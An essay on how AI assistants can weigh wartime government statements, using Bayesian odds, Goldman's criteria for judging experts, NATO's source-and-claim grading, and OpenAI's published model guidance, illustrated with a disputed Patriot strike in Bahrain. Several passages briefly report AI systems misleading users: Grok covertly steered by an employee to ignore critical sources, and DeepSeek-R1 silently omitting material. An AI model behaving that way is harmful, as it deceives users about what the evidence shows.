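In a hypothetical case, a missile hits a row of houses, and before anyone makes a statement, there is a 50% chance that a certain state fired it. If the state did fire it, it would deny this 90% of the time and admit it 10%. If it didn't, it would deny firing it 98% of the time, wrongly admit it 0.5%, and otherwise say nothing.

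Out of 1,000 such blasts, the state would be guilty of 500 and deny 450 of them. It would be innocent of the other 500 and deny 490. Of these 940 denials, 450 would be false, so a denial lowers the probability that the state is guilty only from 50% to about 48% (450 / 940).

An admission is much more informative. The guilty state would make 50 admissions and the innocent state 2.5, so the probability of guilt after an admission is 50 / 52.5, or about 95%.

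The same calculation can be written with odds:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if guilty / chance if innocent)

The fraction is 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92, for the denial and 0.10 / 0.005, or 20, for the admission. A fraction near 1 changes almost nothing. The denial is weak evidence because a guilty state would usually issue the same one, even though this state always tells the truth when it denies something it didn't do.

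Other denials deserve far more weight, as the table shows. Each row starts from 50%.

| Statement | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| State denies firing the missile | 90% | 98% | 48% |
| State that usually owns up denies firing it | 30% | 98% | 23% |
| Ministry denies that it runs a certain welfare scheme | 1% | 98% | 1% |
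| State admits firing the missile | 10% | 0.5% | 95% |

A ministry that runs a welfare scheme wants people to apply, so it would hardly ever deny that the scheme exists. A PIB Fact Check post about a fake helpline can therefore deserve near-complete trust, while a post from the same unit about a lost aircraft deserves little.

When two governments at war contradict each other, hearing both can tell a reader almost nothing about who fired. If the enemy would blame the state for the blast 95% of the time when the state was guilty and 85% of the time when it wasn't, the accusation alone would raise the probability of guilt from 50% to about 53%. The state's denial would bring it back down to about 51%, assuming that neither government's statement depends on the other's.

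If video and satellite images had already raised the probability of guilt to 80%, the denial would lower it only to about 79%. An assistant that treated the denial as the answer would ignore that evidence.

If anyone can repeat a government's check, readers don't have to estimate how honest the government is. For example, a reader might start with a 50% probability that a photograph shows this week's crash, then search for earlier copies of it. If the photograph does show this week's crash, the search would find it in a newspaper report from 2021 only through some mistake about dates, say 0.1% of the time. If the photograph is old, the search might find it in such a report 60% of the time. Finding it there lowers the probability that it shows this week's crash from 50% to about 0.2%.

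That result is still weak evidence about whether an aircraft went down. If people shared pictures of old wrecks 80% of the time after a real loss and 90% of the time when there was none, the old photograph would lower the probability of a loss only from 50% to about 47%.

Nobody knows the real percentages for any government, and they can't be calculated from the cases that outsiders have exposed. But the argument depends only on it being roughly true that a guilty state denies a strike on civilians almost as often as an innocent one.

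### How to choose between sources that disagree

Philosophers have studied a similar problem, in which a layperson must choose between two experts who contradict each other. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) proposes five kinds of evidence the layperson can use: the arguments each expert makes, how many other experts agree, each expert's credentials and the opinions of people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and their past records.

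A ministry at war is often more like an eyewitness than an expert. Goldman, who compares the two, notes that jurors didn't see the crime but can find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. In another of his examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. When President Trump said that Iran's nuclear sites had been obliterated, no damage assessment could have been finished, so he was in a similar position to the speaker and couldn't have known whether he was right.

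In discussing interests, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published studies on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap may exist because companies backed more promising drugs. Still, a company-funded study that reaches an unfavourable conclusion about the company's own drug is more informative than a favourable one, because it is surprising. For the same reason, a government's admission of a loss is more informative than a claim in its own favour.

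Whether a statement goes against a government's interest can change over time. When Prime Minister Abiy spoke about Eritrean atrocities in Axum in 2026, Eritrea had become a rival, so the statement suited him even though it looked like an admission. A state that announces a successful strike on an enemy airbase is boasting, so the 95% in the example doesn't apply.

For the same reason, an AI assistant should rely on records more than on denials. Nobody can have slanted a record to win a dispute that had not yet begun, so a record's date matters as much as whether it is official.

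Agreement between sources is much weaker evidence when they copy each other. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. If a second source would repeat the first one's claim just as often when it is false as when it is true, the repetition adds no evidence. Suppose a newspaper reprints 80% of a ministry's true statements and 80% of its false ones. The likelihood ratio for a reprint is 0.8 / 0.8, or 1, so a statement is no more likely to be true because the newspaper reprinted it.

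An assistant that treats reprints as independent evidence can make large mistakes. In the missile example, the denial lowered the probability of guilt from 50% to 48%. If ten news sites reprint it and the assistant counts each copy as a separate denial, the probability falls to about 30%. With 100 copies it falls to about one in 5,000, even though the copies add no new evidence. By contrast, suppose one newspaper sends its own reporter, who would confirm the denial 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. That confirmation lowers the probability from 48% to about 23%.

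In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but he argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. His objection would hold for an editor who reprints a ministry's statements only on subjects where the ministry has proved reliable, because each reprint would then be some evidence about the claim. But an agency that copies every official statement within minutes makes no such choice, so the warning about copies holds for most wartime news.

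Goldman thinks past records may be a layperson's best evidence about which experts to trust. He gives the example of a prediction that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Only astronomers can judge the prediction now, but anyone there can check it on the day. Laypeople can therefore recognize expertise in those who keep getting such predictions right, without learning astronomy themselves. Some wartime claims also become easy to check later. For example, Central Command's statement that all its fighters were accounted for was out of date within about a day. A developer could log such claims and score each source separately on each type of claim, so that a ministry's good record on forged letters doesn't raise its score on casualties.

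The quality of the arguments is the riskiest of the five for an AI model to rely on. Goldman accepts that a layperson can see a sign of expertise when one expert keeps answering objections and the other never does. But he warns that polish and quick replies are poor signs, because debaters can practise them. Anyone can now produce fluent replies in bulk, and models have accepted impossible statistics that were well presented. Some philosophers also doubt that laypeople can apply tests like these reliably without being experts themselves.

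### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services have long had to use reports from people they don't fully trust. In a draft of *AJP-2.1*, NATO's manual on intelligence procedures, analysts give each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content.

| What is graded | Best grade | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst grade | No basis for judging |
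|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A: completely reliable | B: usually reliable | C: fairly reliable | D: often unreliable | E: unreliable | F |
| Information | 1: completely credible | 2: probably true | 3: possibly true | 4: doubtful | 5: improbable | 6 |

A report from a usually reliable source that is probably true gets B2. Analysts must choose the letter and the number independently, so that a good reputation doesn't make a weak report look strong. They should also consider whether the source had access to what it reports.

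When applied to wartime claims, the letter grades the source and the number grades the claim, two judgments that a "fake" label combines. The video of a Patriot missile over Riffa came from someone nobody could vouch for, but researchers located the camera and the missile's path, so a reader might grade it F2. PIB Fact Check's verdict on the Moga photograph might earn B1. Its denial that Pakistan had destroyed a brigade headquarters might get C6, with a lower letter because the unit has a thinner record on military losses and a 6 because outsiders had nothing to check. An AI assistant that defers to an official source considers the letter but ignores the number.

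NATO also rates confidence separately from probability. "Likely" means 60% to 90%, and "highly likely" means more than 90%. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or comes from doubtful sources, while high confidence requires good information from several kinds of intelligence collection. An assistant could report both, for example by writing that one side likely carried out a strike but that the evidence is thin.

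Lewis and colleagues similarly stated how confident they were in each of their findings about the Bahrain explosion. They were confident that a US-operated battery had fired a Patriot missile and that the missile had flown low over the neighbourhood. They were less certain about the damage, but believed that, on balance, it was consistent with the missile's warhead. Someone who later finds drone debris could reject the last finding and keep the first two.

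The manual contains a warning similar to Goldman's about copies. Circular reporting happens when one unit uses another's report to support its own before headquarters has collated the reports, so a single piece of information can look like two. NATO wants units to avoid this partly so that analysts can trace each report back to whoever collected it. An assistant could apply the same rule to news articles by counting all those that cite the same ministry statement as one.

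The system is imperfect even when trained people use it. Analysts tend to give matching grades such as A1 or C3, which suggests that the source's reputation influences their view of the content. Readers also interpret mismatched grades less consistently than matching ones. AI models, too, can give more weight to a source's name than to what a news story contains.

### What developers have published

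OpenAI has published more detail on this than most companies. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, tells them to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to give each view on a disputed topic attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. This guidance doesn't specify whether a ministry is a reliable source about its own conduct. Acceptance and evidence can also conflict, because a denial copied by a hundred sites can look widely accepted even when the evidence contradicts it.

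Other parts of the document are clearer. It treats refusing to discuss a sensitive event as taking a side, because refusal supports the existing account. In OpenAI's example, a model asked about Tiananmen Square should describe the 1989 massacre and mention that China censors the subject. The document also says that text the model finds through search has no authority as an instruction. If a ministry's web page tells the public to rely only on official sources, the model can report that advice but shouldn't obey it.

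OpenAI also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. In the missile example, an assistant that repeats the denial as fact has a 52% chance of the best outcome and a 48% chance of the worst.

These are partly defaults, so a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can tell the model to argue one side of a political question, and the user may not know. A government department could presumably build a chatbot that favors the department's statements in the same way, though OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. OpenAI has set itself a stricter standard for ChatGPT. It promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

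OpenAI has made a similar promise about national versions of ChatGPT. According to its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If local law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected answer must state what kind of information is missing and why, and must also flag anything added. A reader in a country with wartime censorship would at least know that something was missing, whereas the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has left out sensitive material without telling users.

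The promise covers what OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages outside developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the same principles, but doesn't require them to. It isn't clear which standard would apply to a version that another company ran for a government, as G42 might do for the UAE.

Published principles don't guarantee behaviour either. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. It has also kept revising the text. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Why did Iran bomb the school at Minab?" contains such a premise, and a model that answered it without challenging the premise would repeat President Trump's accusation.

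In its July 2025 prompt, xAI instructed Grok to presume that media viewpoints were biased. China's standard for AI services lets the state influence what a model writes about the state. OpenAI's rule on localisation is meant to prevent this kind of influence.

### The case for deferring anyway

Evacuation orders are the best argument for deference. If civil defence tells a town to leave by nightfall, an assistant should not begin by discussing the government's record. An order is partly a decision that the government has the authority to make, and even someone who doubts the reason for it should usually go. If staying through a real attack would be 1,000 times worse than wasting a night in a shelter, leaving makes sense if the chance of an attack exceeds one in 1,000.

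An assistant should therefore pass on such orders immediately, with the issuer, the time and a link. This fits OpenAI's promise to give ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. If two armies give the same town opposite orders, the assistant has to report both and add what it can find about the safety of the roads. It should also check that an order is genuine, since the account of Karachi's port authority carried a false report of an attack for nearly an hour. It can do all this without accepting the issuing government's account of who shelled the town.

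Military secrecy is a fair reason to withhold some facts. When an American airman was missing inside Iran, publishing his likely position could have got him killed, and an assistant should refuse to help anyone work out such a position. But keeping a secret rarely requires a false statement. Central Command, for example, could have declined to comment on the explosion in Bahrain. An assistant can protect a position or a rescue without repeating a denial as established fact.

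An assistant that doubts its own side's government would help the enemy's propaganda, as some people worry, if it weighed evidence by giving both governments equal space. In tests, some models have given "balanced" answers to questions on which international courts had already assigned responsibility. Russia's state fact checks seem to benefit from this kind of balance, since they made some critics of the war less willing to blame anyone. So an assistant has to state a conclusion when the evidence is strong. It should tell users plainly that Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha, based on the UN's findings and independent reporting, which a reader can accept without trusting Ukraine's government.

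Elected governments, unlike AI companies, also answer to voters. This is a good reason to let governments make policy and to treat a foreign ministry as the authority on what its policy is, but a poor reason to accept a government's account of its own mistakes, because voters can hold officials responsible only for what they know about. The Pentagon had not published its Minab report by the November elections. If assistants had simply repeated the president's accusation against Iran, voters who relied on them would have gone to the polls with the wrong account.

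A harder objection is that a company's judgement would replace a government's. More than a billion people use AI, and a handful of firms decide which sources their assistants prefer. One xAI employee was able to make Grok ignore sources critical of the president. The companies aren't neutral, because they sell to governments and want to keep the contracts. OpenAI recognises a version of this danger in its account of the Model Spec, where it explains that if its models decided which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be ruling on morality very broadly.

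If an assistant defers to a government, the company still has to choose which government and which ministry the assistant trusts. Showing users the sources and reasons lets them disagree with an answer, and publishing the rules lets outsiders complain about them. Both measures limit the company's power, but only partly, because most users won't open the links, and a mistake in one widely used assistant reaches far more people than a mistake in one newspaper.

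The objection that should most change an assistant's behaviour is that it can't investigate much. It can't visit the street or interview the gun crew, and its work on raw footage has been unreliable. Grok declared a real video of Israel's prime minister fake, and it wrongly located the bombed school at Minab in Peshawar and then in Kabul. Newer models may do better, but nobody has measured how well they judge a disputed strike. An assistant that overruled a ministry based on its own reading of a video would often be wrong.

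An AI assistant can attribute each claim, mention what the claimant stands to lose, look for investigations that publish their method, and say when none exists. This takes much less skill than working out what happened, and it is enough to keep the assistant from presenting a denial as fact. An operator that has tested its assistant on past disputes could let it go further and judge who is right.

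### An answer about a disputed strike

Take the explosion in Mahazza, Bahrain. If someone had asked about it on 9 March 2026, the day it happened, a good answer might have been:

> The cause isn't known yet. Bahrain's government blames an Iranian drone. Other reports blame a US Patriot missile that missed its target, and US Central Command calls those reports a lie. A drone is plausible because Iran attacked a refinery on the same island overnight. But neither Bahrain nor the US has published evidence of one, and both would have reason to deny an accident with a Patriot. If you are in the area, it's safest to follow civil-defence instructions and stay away from debris.

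This answer gives the official denial in full, but also identifies who issued it and their motive. Apart from the safety advice, it would be the same for someone in Manama, Washington or Tehran.

The answer should change once there is more to go on:

> A US-operated Patriot missile probably caused most of the damage. Bahrain first blamed an Iranian drone and did not mention a Patriot. On 21 March it acknowledged that a Patriot was involved, but said the missile had intercepted a drone and had not misfired. Lewis and colleagues, of the Middlebury Institute, concluded from a video and satellite images that a US-operated Patriot flew low over the neighbourhood and probably caused most of the damage. Reuters showed their analysis to outside experts, and none disputed the conclusion. Nobody has publicly shown debris from a drone or from the missile, so it is still unclear whether a drone was there.

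Here the assistant says "probably", which would mean between 60% and 90% on NATO's scale. It gives the most weight to Bahrain's admission about the Patriot, because that went against the government's earlier story, and to an analysis that others could check. It gives much less weight to Bahrain's claim that the missile hit a drone, which still protects both governments. In the last sentence, the assistant tells the user which evidence would settle the matter, so someone who later hears of a find in Mahazza knows to ask again.

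The same method gives a firmer answer about the school at Minab, because American officials described findings that US forces had struck it, though they had reason to wish otherwise. An assistant that called the case "disputed" because the president had blamed Iran would give his accusation more weight than his own investigators' findings.
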